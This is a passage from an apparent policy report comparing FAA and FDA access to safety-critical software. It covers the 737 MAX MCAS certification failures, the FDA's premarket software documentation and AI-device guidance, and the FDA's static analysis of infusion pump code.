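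Knowing what to ask for mattered more. The certification of the MAX produced 88 issue papers, which describe features of an aircraft, and none dealt specifically with MCAS. The technical review panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have required one if they had fully understood the system, and that it would probably have identified the potential for the stabiliser to overpower the elevator. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to the existing speed trim system that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA didn't examine it in detail.

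In 2013, some Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A designee approved the plan. Boeing replied in September 2020 that it had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and had called it new. The House committee accepted that some of Boeing's communications did so, and that the speed-trim description was technically accurate. Even so, an official who is told that a system slightly extends an old one has little reason to request its design data.

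A shortage of staff may help explain why the FAA delegated so much. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43% of the FAA safety employees who responded said the agency delegated too many certification activities. However, more engineers alone would not have fixed the FAA's failure to pass news of the redesign from its certification side to the evaluation group, which needed it.

Republicans on the committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, and the report's harshest judgments are the majority staff's own. But its account of the certification documents relies largely on the inspector general and the technical review panel, and Boeing later admitted deceiving the evaluation group. The evidence points mainly to a lack of candour by Boeing, which was able to withhold information because FAA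 officials didn't know what to ask and their offices didn't share what they knew. The rules also allowed some omissions, since the FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no failure to comply with the regulations.

### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021 and agreed the same day to defer prosecution. Boeing accepted responsibility and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equaled the amount Boeing calculated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The department decided that Boeing didn't need an independent monitor, partly because it considered the misconduct neither widespread nor facilitated by senior management.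 A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the single conspiracy charge, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 prosecutors offered a non-prosecution agreement instead, citing improvements at Boeing and the risk of losing before a jury (Fortune, 2025). The deal required Boeing to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures, and let it choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025).

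O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that he had no authority to refuse, even though the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Families of the victims appealed. In March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court lacked jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May, it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no conviction for misleading the FAA, although prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

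### The disclosure duty in the 2020 Act

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires applicants for a large airliner's type certificate to submit safety-critical information to the FAA, even where the agency has delegated the related findings. This duty no longer depends on an FAA official first suspecting a problem. The Act's definition of safety-critical information comes close to describing MCAS. It includes the design details and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, any failure that the applicant expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any poor handling quality that meets the rules only because of added software. The applicant must also report any later design change that would materially alter what it has submitted.

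The Act also limits delegation. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will behave, unless the task is routine. Under this rule, an FAA official would have had to review Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times. The FAA must also approve the individuals a company chooses as designees, and supervisors at makers of large airliners face civil penalties for interfering with the designees' work. For each application for a new large airliner, the agency must assemble a team from several disciplines to coordinate its review, which should help with the divide between offices.

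The fines for violating the disclosure duty are modest. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, it would take 244 violations for the fines to exceed what Boeing saved on training. Losing a certificate or having it delayed would cost far more, but the FAA can impose that cost only if it discovers the omission.

There is little public evidence of the Act's effect. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its designees and reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. The panel found that managers could still retaliate, for instance through decisions about pay. The reorganisation is encouraging, but the panel's findings concern pressure on designees and don't establish whether the FAA now learns of design changes in time.

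### The documents behind the return to service

While the FAA was reviewing Boeing's repairs, the Flyers Rights Education Fund filed a FOIA request for the documents the agency was relying on, and then sued. The FAA found more than 100 documents, released some, and withheld or redacted most under Exemption 4 as confidential commercial information.

The group accepted that Boeing customarily kept the information private, so the argument turned to what the government had promised. The Supreme Court had left open whether a promise of privacy is always necessary. In 2021 the district judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, didn't need to decide, because she found that the FAA had given one. The Justice Department's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2021), a summary of her ruling, lists three express assurances:

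- FAA Order 8110.4C, the agency's instructions for type certification, forbids staff to release an applicant's proprietary information to anyone who lacks the applicant's written permission. It covers descriptive and design data and the data that support them.
- Advisory Circular 20-179, the FAA's guidance on retained records, tells applicants that its employees must protect proprietary data from unauthorised release.
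- An agreement between the FAA and Boeing, dated 24 May 1982, requires the agency to get written permission before it copies Boeing's information or incorporates it into airworthiness documents that the FAA prepares. The FAA must also seek Boeing's response to any request for public disclosure of certain approval records.

The judge also found implied assurances in the FAA's long practice of keeping such material private. The group objected that the FAA had promised only to follow the law, including FOIA. She answered that FOIA itself exempts confidential commercial information. Her reasoning is somewhat circular, since the information counted as confidential partly because of the promise. The ruling also means that a 1982 agreement helped determine what the public could learn about an aircraft that Boeing began developing in 2011.

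On appeal, the group argued that a company loses any reasonable expectation of secrecy once the government tells it that its information will become public. The FAA accepted that principle but denied having told Boeing this. The group pointed to the FAA Administrator's promises of transparency and to the Boeing chief executive's promise of "the most open book the world has ever seen". In June 2023 the appeals court ruled for the FAA. Tatel wrote for the court that these general promises were far from an explicit commitment to release the documents, particularly when the FAA had told applicants the opposite in Order 8110.4C.

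Four of the documents contained the FAA's own comments. The group wanted the exemption to cover only passages that repeated or summarised Boeing's information, so that the agency would have to release its own analysis. The court rejected that distinction because analysis can reveal the data behind it. But it said that an agency must explain why it can't release what it wrote, and that it can often release part. The FAA had released two of the four documents with redactions and withheld the other two completely.

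The group also called Boeing's methods of showing compliance secret law. Some methods are public and open to any applicant, but Boeing had developed its own for the MAX. The court ruled that these weren't law because it found no rule requiring the FAA to let Boeing or anyone else use them for another aircraft. Tables of contents also stayed secret; a Boeing paralegal had told the court that they offered a "roadmap" to how the company obtains certification. The FAA reviewed Boeing's objections itself, and when it disagreed with one, Boeing withdrew it and the agency released the material.

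### Outside scrutiny and commercial secrecy

Six aviation safety experts filed a brief in support of the group. The case for outside scrutiny was unusually strong because the FAA had already approved the aircraft once on incomplete information and was now asking passengers to trust its judgment of the repair. Outside engineers might have asked questions that officials had missed. The public could read descriptions of the safety analyses in layman's terms, but engineers could not check the calculations from descriptions of their results.

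Boeing objected that release would help its competitors, and the FAA agreed. The agency also said the safety analyses revealed how Boeing had designed its flight-control software, and further redaction would leave only meaningless fragments. These are reasonable objections to publishing the documents, but much weaker objections to letting a few independent engineers read them under a duty of confidentiality. FOIA doesn't offer that option. A document the FAA must release to one requester is in practice available to Boeing's rivals too.

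The House committee obtained far more than Flyers Rights did. It received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and made some of Boeing's internal documents public. Its staff read the FAA's draft review of MCAS remotely through the agency's website. But the committee opened its investigation only after the second crash.

The MAX case offers little support for another argument for secrecy, that it encourages companies to tell regulators more. The 1982 agreement and the 2007 Order 8110.4C were both in place when Boeing's technical pilots did not tell the FAA about the redesign. According to the Justice Department, the pilots were protecting the Level B training decision, and its account doesn't suggest that they feared a leak.

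## What the FDA receives before a software-driven medical device is sold

The FAA could have inspected the design of MCAS, but its engineers didn't know enough to ask. The FDA relies less on its reviewers knowing what to ask for, because it asks every applicant whose device contains software for a standard set of documents and keeps the copies. The documents describe what the software must do, what could go wrong, how the company tested it and which known faults remain, but they don't include source code.

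### One list for every route to market

A device with software reaches the market by the same routes as any other. A 510(k) applicant must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, while an applicant for De Novo classification or premarket approval must provide reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective.

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the same software documents for all three routes. It replaced a 2005 version. The guidance isn't binding, and an applicant may send something else if that satisfies the law.

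Unlike DO-178C, the guidance doesn't cover how to build software. Its two levels, Basic and Enhanced, determine only how much the applicant sends in.

### Basic or Enhanced Documentation

An applicant should provide Enhanced Documentation if faulty software could endanger the patient, the user or someone nearby, and the danger carries a "probable risk" that the person will die or be seriously hurt. The word "probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks. Every other device with software needs Basic Documentation.

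The applicant must judge the risk before considering any risk controls. A ventilator maker can't justify Basic documentation by arguing that an alarm would alert a nurse if the software stopped the airflow. The applicant must also consider foreseeable misuse and the chance that weak security lets someone tamper with the device. The FDA acknowledges that the probability of a software failure is often hard to estimate, and in some cases it recommends assuming that the failure will happen.

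The guidance contains 27 examples. Thirteen, including a forehead thermometer, call for Basic Documentation, 13, including a pacemaker, call for Enhanced Documentation, and one is a hip implant with no software. The FDA generally expects Enhanced Documentation for devices in its highest risk class, but an applicant can argue otherwise. For instance, one implant in that class measures pressure in the artery to the lungs. The FDA rates it Basic because all the software is in an external reader, while the serious risks come from the implant and the procedure to insert it.

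### What is on the list

The list has ten items, and Enhanced Documentation adds to three of them. Unit tests check one small part of a program by itself, integration tests check that parts work together, and system tests check the whole product. IEC 62304 is an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software.

| Document | Basic | Added for Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation level | The level chosen and the reasons | Nothing |
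| Software description | Features, inputs, outputs and platforms | Nothing |
| Risk management file | Plan, assessment of hazards and controls, final report | Nothing |
| Requirements specification | What the software must do, including limits and error handling | Nothing |
| Architecture diagrams | Modules, connections and flows of data | Nothing |
| Design specification | Not submitted | How the design carries out every requirement |
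| Development and maintenance practices | A summary, or a declaration of conformity to parts of IEC 62304 | Complete configuration management and maintenance plans, or a broader declaration |
| Testing | A summary of all testing, with the protocol and report for system tests | Protocols and reports for unit and integration tests |
| Version history | Every tested version and what changed | Nothing |
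| Unresolved anomalies | Known faults left in the software, their effects and the reasons for leaving them | Nothing |

The design specification is the most revealing addition because it explains how the software will do what the requirements state. The maker of a Basic device does not have to submit a specification but should still write one and keep it in its design records, and the FDA can ask for it during the review. The FDA expects engineers to have worked from the specification. If a company writes its design records long after the software, the FDA may doubt that the company controlled the design process.

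The applicant must give the FDA a list of unresolved anomalies, which can include only faults the company has found. For each fault, the company explains how it found the fault, what caused it if known, how it could affect safety, and why the company hasn't fixed it.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer checks the source code. The FDA defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that the output of each phase of development meets the requirements for that phase. Its examples include inspecting the code, walking through it with colleagues, and tracing it to the design specification and the tests. The FDA receives a summary of the manufacturer's coding standards and verification methods, but not the code.

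### An image viewer and an insulin controller

A hypothetical company files two 510(k) notifications, one for a viewer that displays X-rays to doctors and lets them adjust the brightness, and one for a controller that takes readings from a glucose sensor and tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. In its examples, the FDA assigns Basic Documentation to a radiology display and Enhanced Documentation to both an infusion pump and a continuous glucose monitor. The company therefore files Basic Documentation for the viewer and, because too much insulin can kill a patient, Enhanced Documentation for the controller.

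For the viewer, the FDA receives the requirements, the diagrams, the risk file and the results of the system tests. The company keeps the design specification and the detailed records of the unit and integration tests.

One hazard is that the controller might calculate a dose from an old glucose reading, so the company writes a requirement that the software ignore any reading more than ten minutes old. The design specification describes how the software calculates a reading's age. A unit test checks that calculation, an integration test checks it with the sensor attached, and in a system test an engineer disconnects the sensor and confirms that dosing stops. The FDA recommends that the company give each of these items an identifier so that a reviewer can trace the hazard through the file to the tests.

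Suppose the programmer stored the time in a 16-bit counter, as in the low-fuel light. The program calculates a reading's age by subtracting the time of the reading from the current time, and the result goes back to zero after about 18 hours. If the sensor fails, the controller correctly stops dosing ten minutes later. But if nobody replaces the sensor within 18 hours, the last reading looks new again, and the controller gives insulin based on it for ten minutes.

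With Basic Documentation, the reviewer would see a sensible requirement and a system test that the software passed. With Enhanced Documentation, the reviewer could also notice the problem in the design specification, which may state the size of the counter, or in the unit test protocol, which lists the ages that the tester tried. If the oldest was one hour, an alert reviewer could ask what happens after a day. The reviewer could find the answer in the code, but only the company's staff have read it.

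### Asking for more

The FDA describes its list as the minimum it generally needs, and reviewers may request anything else they need to evaluate the device. Sonja Fulmer, an official in the FDA's digital health centre, repeated this to companies in the agency's webinar *Final Guidance* (2023). When reviewers send such a request to a 510(k) applicant, the review clock stops until the applicant replies, and the FDA normally treats the notification as withdrawn if it doesn't receive a full reply within 180 days.

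The guidance does not rule out requesting source code, but federal law limits what the FDA can demand. When the agency asks a 510(k) applicant to show that a device with different technology is substantially equivalent, it may request only information necessary for that decision and must consider the least burdensome way to provide it. A similar principle applies to premarket approval. A reviewer therefore needs a reason to ask for the code, and will usually have to find it in the submitted documents.

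Many of these documents show how a company worked, and a company can keep excellent records even if its code is mediocre. Others, such as test reports, which compare expected results with observed ones, give evidence about the software itself. The FDA defends its approach by citing the least-burdensome principle. It says it used its experience of reviewing device software to identify the minimum information it generally needs, and Fulmer added that developers should already have this information. The defence is reasonable on cost, because the FDA handles thousands of device filings a year and would need far more staff to read all the code in each. However, the guidance contains no data on how often reviewers miss a serious fault that they could have found in the code.

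The FAA's site visits show that a regulator can read some of the code without reading all of it. In a 510(k) review, the FDA generally doesn't even assess whether the company complies with its manufacturing quality rules, so it may clear a device without any official having compared the documents with the program. (The FDA can inspect manufacturers, and its own engineers have analysed the code of infusion pumps.)

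### Software and secrets from other companies

Few companies write all the software in their devices. The FDA uses the term off-the-shelf software for generally available components, such as operating systems and display libraries, whose life cycle the manufacturer can't fully control. The applicant must say whether its device contains any, and the FDA may then ask for more information. A separate FDA guidance recommends that makers of riskier devices provide assurance about how the vendor developed the component, and suggests auditing the vendor. A large software company has little reason to let one medical customer audit it, so the manufacturer may have to test the component from the outside and design the device to cope if the component fails.

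A software bill of materials lists the software components in a product, whether commercial, open-source, off-the-shelf or written by the manufacturer. Federal law requires one for "cyber devices", which broadly means devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, the FDA and hospitals can use the list to work out which devices contain it, but they can't judge a component's quality from its name and version number.

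Some vendors are willing to show their secrets to the FDA but not to their own customers. For them, the FDA accepts device master files. Suppose that the insulin controller's maker buys the formula that predicts blood sugar from a vendor that won't disclose how it works. The process then goes as follows:

1. The vendor sends the design and test data directly to the FDA, which stores them as a master file.
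2. The vendor gives the controller's maker a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file for that product.
3. The maker includes the letter in its own filing.
4. The FDA reads the master file as part of its review of the controller. It doesn't approve or reject the file by itself.
5. If the reviewers find a problem, they send the details to the vendor and tell the maker only that the file has a deficiency.

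The FDA still uses the master file system. A list of its recent guidance includes a November 2025 document on where to send "cross-center" master files.

A master file lets a vendor show its formula to the FDA without revealing it to the device maker. The FAA leaves the protection of such secrets largely to contracts and designees. Under the FDA's arrangement, though, the maker is still responsible for a device it doesn't fully understand. Its engineers have to write a risk assessment without knowing how the formula behaves with unusual readings, and the FDA may be the only party that has seen both the formula and the rest of the design. The arrangement also depends on the vendor's consent.

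### What the FDA asks about AI

In its 2023 guidance, the FDA already asks applicants that use machine learning to describe their methods, training data and what they did about bias. It asks for much more in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

The draft explains why the FDA needs to know about the data. If photographs of skin cancers tend to include a ruler and photographs of harmless moles don't, a model may learn to recognise rulers instead of cancer. It will still score well if the test photographs have the same flaw, and reading the training code wouldn't reveal the problem because the flaw is in the data.

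Applicants should explain where, when and how they collected the training and test data, how much they have, and who labelled it. They also describe the patients by age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and list the equipment used. The FDA asks for this description of the training data, not a copy of the data. The model's developers shouldn't have access to the test data, and it should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data. The FDA suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse sites in the United States may be appropriate for clinical validation.

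The applicant also describes the model's architecture, its inputs and outputs, and the methods and settings used in training. The description should be detailed enough "to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". This is a demanding standard, because a rival with suitable data could use such a description to copy the model. Under the draft, the applicant should also provide "model parameters", a term that in machine learning usually means the weights, but as part of an explanation of the model and not as a file that the FDA could run.

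Many applicants start from a model that someone else has trained. They should identify how they obtained the model and what data it was originally trained on, which may be difficult if its developer keeps the data secret. A master file could help if the developer were willing to submit one.

Performance evidence comes from studies with success criteria fixed in advance. The FDA wants results for subgroups as well as for all patients, since a good average can hide poor results in one group. It also wants to know exactly which version the company tested, so that nobody can adjust the model after seeing the test data. For devices that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a study comparing doctors' performance with and without the device.

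A model's performance can also decline after it goes on sale, for example when a hospital starts treating different patients. The draft encourages companies to plan how to detect this, but the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan in a 510(k) notification. The agency may require one for a new type of device on the De Novo route, or make one a condition of premarket approval.

The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations called it at least partly redundant with existing guidance. The FDA gave the final version second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. It moved the guidance to its top tier for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Until the FDA finalises the draft, the 2023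 guidance is its settled position on what to submit, though reviewers can already ask the draft's questions in individual cases.

Generative AI is harder to test before sale because the same input can produce different outputs. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use it. The paper ranks risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It hasn't adopted this as policy, and the paper isn't draft guidance.

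### Updates approved in advance

Retraining a model changes the device, and a significant change normally requires a new filing. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company can then release changes that are consistent with the plan without a new filing.

The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024) and another final version in August 2025, summarised in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

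For example, a company might sell software that flags possible lung tumours on scans. The company's plan could allow it to retrain the model on images from two new makes of scanner and test the new version on 1,000 scans the developers have never seen. The company could release the new version only if that version found at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms. Teaching the model to detect broken ribs would fall outside the plan and could require a new filing.

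The FDA approves the test for the update but doesn't see the updated model before it reaches patients. This is sensible for frequent small changes, since a full review of each would delay improvements, but it means the agency relies more on the company to run the test honestly. The law lets the FDA include some safeguards in a plan, such as performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

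### Secrecy rules and public summaries

The FDA holds many documents that companies would otherwise keep, so its secrecy rules matter a great deal. Besides the Trade Secrets Act, an FDA-specific provision, 21 U.S.C. 331(j), protects trade secrets about a method or process that were acquired under the agency's main powers to review products and inspect companies. It makes it a crime for anyone to reveal these secrets or use them to their own advantage, and a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. The provision allows disclosure within the health department and to courts in relevant cases under the same law, and it doesn't authorise the FDA to withhold information from Congress.

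The provision applies to "any person", so on its face it covers a contractor's employees, whom the Trade Secrets Act generally doesn't cover. But it protects less information than the Act does, because it applies only to methods and processes that qualify as trade secrets. Another law would have to protect a company's sales forecasts, for instance.

The FDA's disclosure regulation, 21 CFR 20.61, covers both trade secrets and confidential commercial information, the two categories in Exemption 4. Its definition of a trade secret closely follows the narrow one in the 1983 appeals court ruling, which concerned FDA records on lens implants for the eye. It defines confidential commercial information as valuable business information of a kind that its owner customarily holds in strict confidence. The regulation goes further than Exemption 4 by stating that such material is not available to the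 public. Companies can mark the passages they consider confidential, and the FDA normally gives them a chance to object before it releases anything that might qualify.

The public still learns something about most devices. The FDA publishes a detailed summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness after premarket approval, and a decision summary when it grants a De Novo request. A 510(k) applicant can provide a summary that explains why its device is equivalent to an earlier one. Or it can promise to give anyone who asks in writing the safety and effectiveness information in its notification, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

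For AI-enabled devices, the 2025 draft would add the type of model, the data used to develop and test it, the patients' demographics, and how the company will update it, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA suggests presenting this as a model card, a short standard description of a model and its limits. Companies would leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so outside researchers could learn how well a model performed in the company's study but would rarely have enough detail to rebuild it.

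## The FDA's own analysis of infusion pump code

The FDA seldom reads a device's source code before the device goes on sale, but its engineers have read the code of some devices that failed afterwards. In 2010 they also offered to examine the code of new infusion pumps, which deliver drugs, nutrients and other fluids into a patient at a set rate. They made the offer after five years of problems with pumps already in use.

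### Five years of pump failures

From 2005 through 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, according to the FDA's white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). In 14 of the recalls, there was a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. In another 70, the likely harm was temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm was remote. FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010) put the number of deaths in the reports at more than 500, and the Los Angeles Times' *Medical device software criticized as under-regulated* (2011) put it at more than 700. An adverse event report links a pump to an injury but doesn't establish that the pump caused it.

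Some manufacturers blamed most of the problems on staff who entered the wrong data. The FDA accepted that users made some of the errors, but it attributed many of the events to flaws in design and engineering, which it found across manufacturers and types of pump. User errors and design faults can be hard to tell apart. One pump had a software fault, called "key bounce", that occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two. A nurse who meant to enter 10 millilitres an hour could end up with 100, and anyone who checked the pump later might well conclude that the nurse had typed 100.

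In July 2007 a critically ill patient was receiving insulin, an anaesthetic and blood pressure medication through one pump when all three of its channels failed. Staff replaced the pump too late to prevent brain death. According to the Los Angeles Times, the adverse event report attributed the failure to a memory buffer overflow and said that software the manufacturer had installed the year before had caused several adverse events in a short time.

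### Finding a fault without running the program

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for data. If the program writes more than the buffer can hold, the excess may overwrite neighbouring data that another part of the program needs.

Suppose a pump reserves 16 bytes for the name of a drug and stores the infusion rate in the next four. The program copies in whatever name the hospital's drug list supplies, without checking the length. At one byte per letter, "morphine" fits, but a 20-letter name overwrites the infusion rate. Testers could run the pump for months with common drugs and never see this happen.

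A static analysis tool examines code without running it. It reads the source code much as a compiler does, but replaces actual values with symbols. In this example, it might use n for the length of the name and follow n along the paths through the program. If nothing limits n to 16 before the copying instruction, the tool issues a warning that gives the location of the fault and the condition that triggers it, n > 16. If the programmer adds a check that rejects longer names, the warning should disappear.

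The same technique can find other programming errors, such as two parts of a program interfering with each other because of their timing. It is much worse at finding errors that depend on what the device is for. The 16-bit counter in the low-fuel light goes back to zero as the rules of some programming languages require, so a tool might well pass it. A tool would also have had no basis for flagging MCAS's reliance on one sensor, because Boeing had designed it that way.

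Some warnings are false alarms, which arise because the tool lacks specialist knowledge about the code, according to Medical Device Network. For example, the hospital's drug list might never contain a name longer than 12 letters, but the tool doesn't have that information, so an engineer has to check. Paul Anderson, a vice president at the toolmaker GrammaTech, told the site that the challenge was to keep false alarms very low while still finding the interesting bugs. Raoul Jetley, an FDA researcher who worked with Anderson, said that the technology of the time couldn't completely eliminate false alarms and missed faults.

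These tools also cover less of a program than is sometimes claimed. Anderson wrote in Medical Design Briefs' *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects* that they can examine all possible paths through it, but Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis*, a promotional article about the same GrammaTech tool, CodeSonar, states that neither static analysis nor ordinary testing can cover every path. Jones, Jetley and Abraham (2010), in *A Formal Methods-based verification approach to medical device software analysis*, distinguish tools that look for suspicious patterns from mathematical methods that can prove a program free of a defined set of errors. Even that proof wouldn't rule out a formula that calculates the wrong dose.

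The FDA still had a good reason to try the technique. On a web page about its pump research, it acknowledged that checking how a company develops software gives "only indirect insight" into the software's quality. It added that comprehensively testing a whole system was beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest devices. Modern pumps could contain more than 100,000 lines of code, or more than 170,000 according to Jones and colleagues, far too much for an official to read unaided.

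### The laboratory's case study

The FDA set up a software forensics unit in 2004 with about ten specialists, including a physicist who had designed military satellites, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Finds Many Possibly Life-Threatening Medical Equipment Malfunctions Result From Software Problems*. FDA specialists found the flaw that had made one drug pump deliver heavy overdoses, which led to a recall and a rewrite of the software, according to Health Imaging's *FDA warns that spread of computers creates new dangers for medical devices*.

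Normally the manufacturer investigates a serious failure and reports to the FDA. If the agency doubts the investigation or the remedy, it can investigate the failure itself, and it can order a recall if the danger is great enough. Jetley and Anderson described this arrangement in a 2008 article, excerpted in GrammaTech's *FDA's Use of CodeSonar® Detailed in Embedded Systems Design*. Device failures are often hard to reproduce, so investigators traditionally had to read the code by hand, which is slow for someone who has never seen it. The FDA laboratory tried static analysis to speed this up. Jetley, Anderson and Paul Jones also presented a paper on CodeSonar and medical devices in June 2008, at a workshop listed in NIST's *Static Analysis Workshop (SAW 2008)*.

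In the best-known case, the laboratory used CodeSonar on one device and found more than 100 defects "underlying critical functions" in 210 person-hours, Mobility Engineering reported. The FDA considered this much faster than a fully manual analysis. Anderson described what may be the same case in more detail in Medical Design Briefs. That device had 200,000 lines of code and had failed in the field. Its manufacturer knew of 118 bugs from complaints. CodeSonar found 82 of them and another 45 that nobody had reported.

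| | Known from complaints | Not yet reported |
|---|---|---|
| CodeSonar found it | 82 | 45 |
| CodeSonar missed it | 36 | Unknown |

CodeSonar found 82 of the 118 known bugs, or 69%. If it found the same share of the unreported bugs, the 45 it found would be out of a total of about 65, and both the tool and the complaints would have missed about 20. The true number is probably higher, because some kinds of bug can't be detected by the tool and are also unlikely to prompt a complaint, such as one that makes a dose slightly wrong without anyone noticing.

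The figures are encouraging, but they come from articles that promote the tool, and Anderson's company sold it. Neither article gives the number of false alarms, so it isn't clear how much of the 210 hours was spent checking them. The articles also don't identify the device or the fault that made it fail, or state how many of the defects could have hurt a patient. A device that has already failed in the field may also have worse code than most.

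Both accounts also omit how the FDA obtained the code. The circumstances suggest that it had considerable leverage, because a manufacturer whose product has failed, and whose own investigation is in doubt, has good reason to cooperate with an agency that can order a recall. An applicant with a new device and no record of accidents is under less pressure to show its code.

Anderson said the FDA was reluctant to assess code directly because its resources were limited. At 210 hours per device and about 1,800 working hours per person a year, ten specialists could analyse some 85 devices a year, while the FDA receives thousands of device filings. But thirty infusion pump submissions would take only 6,300 hours, or three and a half years of one person's time. The FDA could probably have checked the code of every new pump in a group that size if the companies had provided it.

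### An invitation to send code

On 23 April 2010 the FDA wrote to infusion pump manufacturers, offering to run static analysis on their code before premarket review. Its experts would look for programming errors while the manufacturer could still correct them cheaply. Submitting code was voluntary, but the offer was part of a wider initiative that Jeffrey Shuren, head of the agency's device centre, described as the first time the FDA had used its authority across an entire class of devices, FDAnews reported.

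There is no public evidence of how many manufacturers accepted the offer. The FDA's later web page, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, lists it among the agency's accomplishments. The page gives figures for other parts of the initiative but not the number of companies that sent code, and it reports no defects found through the FDA's analysis.

A manufacturer had some reason to accept, since a free analysis might prevent a recall, but it also had reasons to refuse. The FDA would hold a copy of the manufacturer's most valuable trade secret. If the new pump shared code with one already on sale, the analysis might reveal a defect that the company then had to report or repair. The company could also buy the same kind of tool and run it in private, and the FDA seems to have been content with that. The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Software Forensics Lab* reported that the agency hoped manufacturers would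 eventually pay for such checks themselves. Jetley told Medical Device Network that the FDA encouraged static analysis but would not require any particular technique.

*Killed by Code* (Sandler, Ohrstrom and colleagues, 2010) called the offer a step in the right direction but insufficient because it wasn't mandatory. The paper, written for the Software Freedom Law Center, which represents developers of open-source software, argued that makers of life-critical implants should publish their code. Outside engineers could then have looked for faults, but the manufacturers would have lost their trade secrets. As a fallback, the paper proposed that the FDA keep a repository of the software in implanted devices, so that the code would survive if a manufacturer went bankrupt. The repository could stay confidential, and officials would already have the code when a device failed, which voluntary submission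 doesn't guarantee.

The FDA also sought a way to improve pump software without seeing manufacturers' code. It worked with the University of Pennsylvania and a Fraunhofer research centre in Maryland to develop the Generic Infusion Pump, a public set of safety models and specifications. A manufacturer could adapt these and check its own program against them. This keeps trade secrets inside the company, but the FDA learns the result only if the company reports it.

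### Structured arguments and factory inspections

In draft guidance of April 2010, the FDA asked manufacturers to explain their designs in more engineering detail. The final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommended that they present this information as a safety assurance case. This is a structured argument that a device is safe, in which each claim is supported by narrower claims and ultimately by evidence.

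For the pump with key bounce, the top claim might be that the pump never delivers more than the nurse intended. One supporting claim would be that each key press registers only once. The company might explain that the software ignores a second signal within 50 milliseconds of the first, and support this with a test of 10,000 presses. A reviewer can then question a particular step in the argument, such as whether the test included a worn keypad. An ordinary file might contain the same test report without explaining which danger the test was meant to rule out.

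An assurance case is still the company's own account, so if the company never thought of key bounce, the case will omit it and a reviewer may not notice. Neither static analysis nor an assurance case is a good substitute for the other, because static analysis can find programming errors the company has overlooked, and an assurance case can expose bad assumptions that no tool would recognise.

The FDA tested the approach on thirty 510(k) submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. It found that manufacturers took longer to answer its questions, but more pumps gained clearance and fewer companies withdrew their submissions. The FDA's review time didn't change significantly. The FDA summary doesn't give the size of these effects or describe the comparison behind them. These outcomes also don't measure safety, because clearances could have risen either because companies designed better pumps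 or because they explained their existing designs better.

In November 2011 the agency also began inspecting pump manufacturers and eventually visited all 20 that were then registered and making pumps. Companies with the most serious findings faced continual surveillance or repeat inspections until they corrected the problems, and the rest could expect a visit every two years. The FDA reported an overall improvement but gave no figures. It didn't report that inspectors had examined any code.

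The FDA also warned in its final guidance that it might inspect a factory before clearing a new pump. An inspection at that stage gives the FDA much more leverage, because the company can't sell the pump until the FDA is satisfied.

### What an inspector may see

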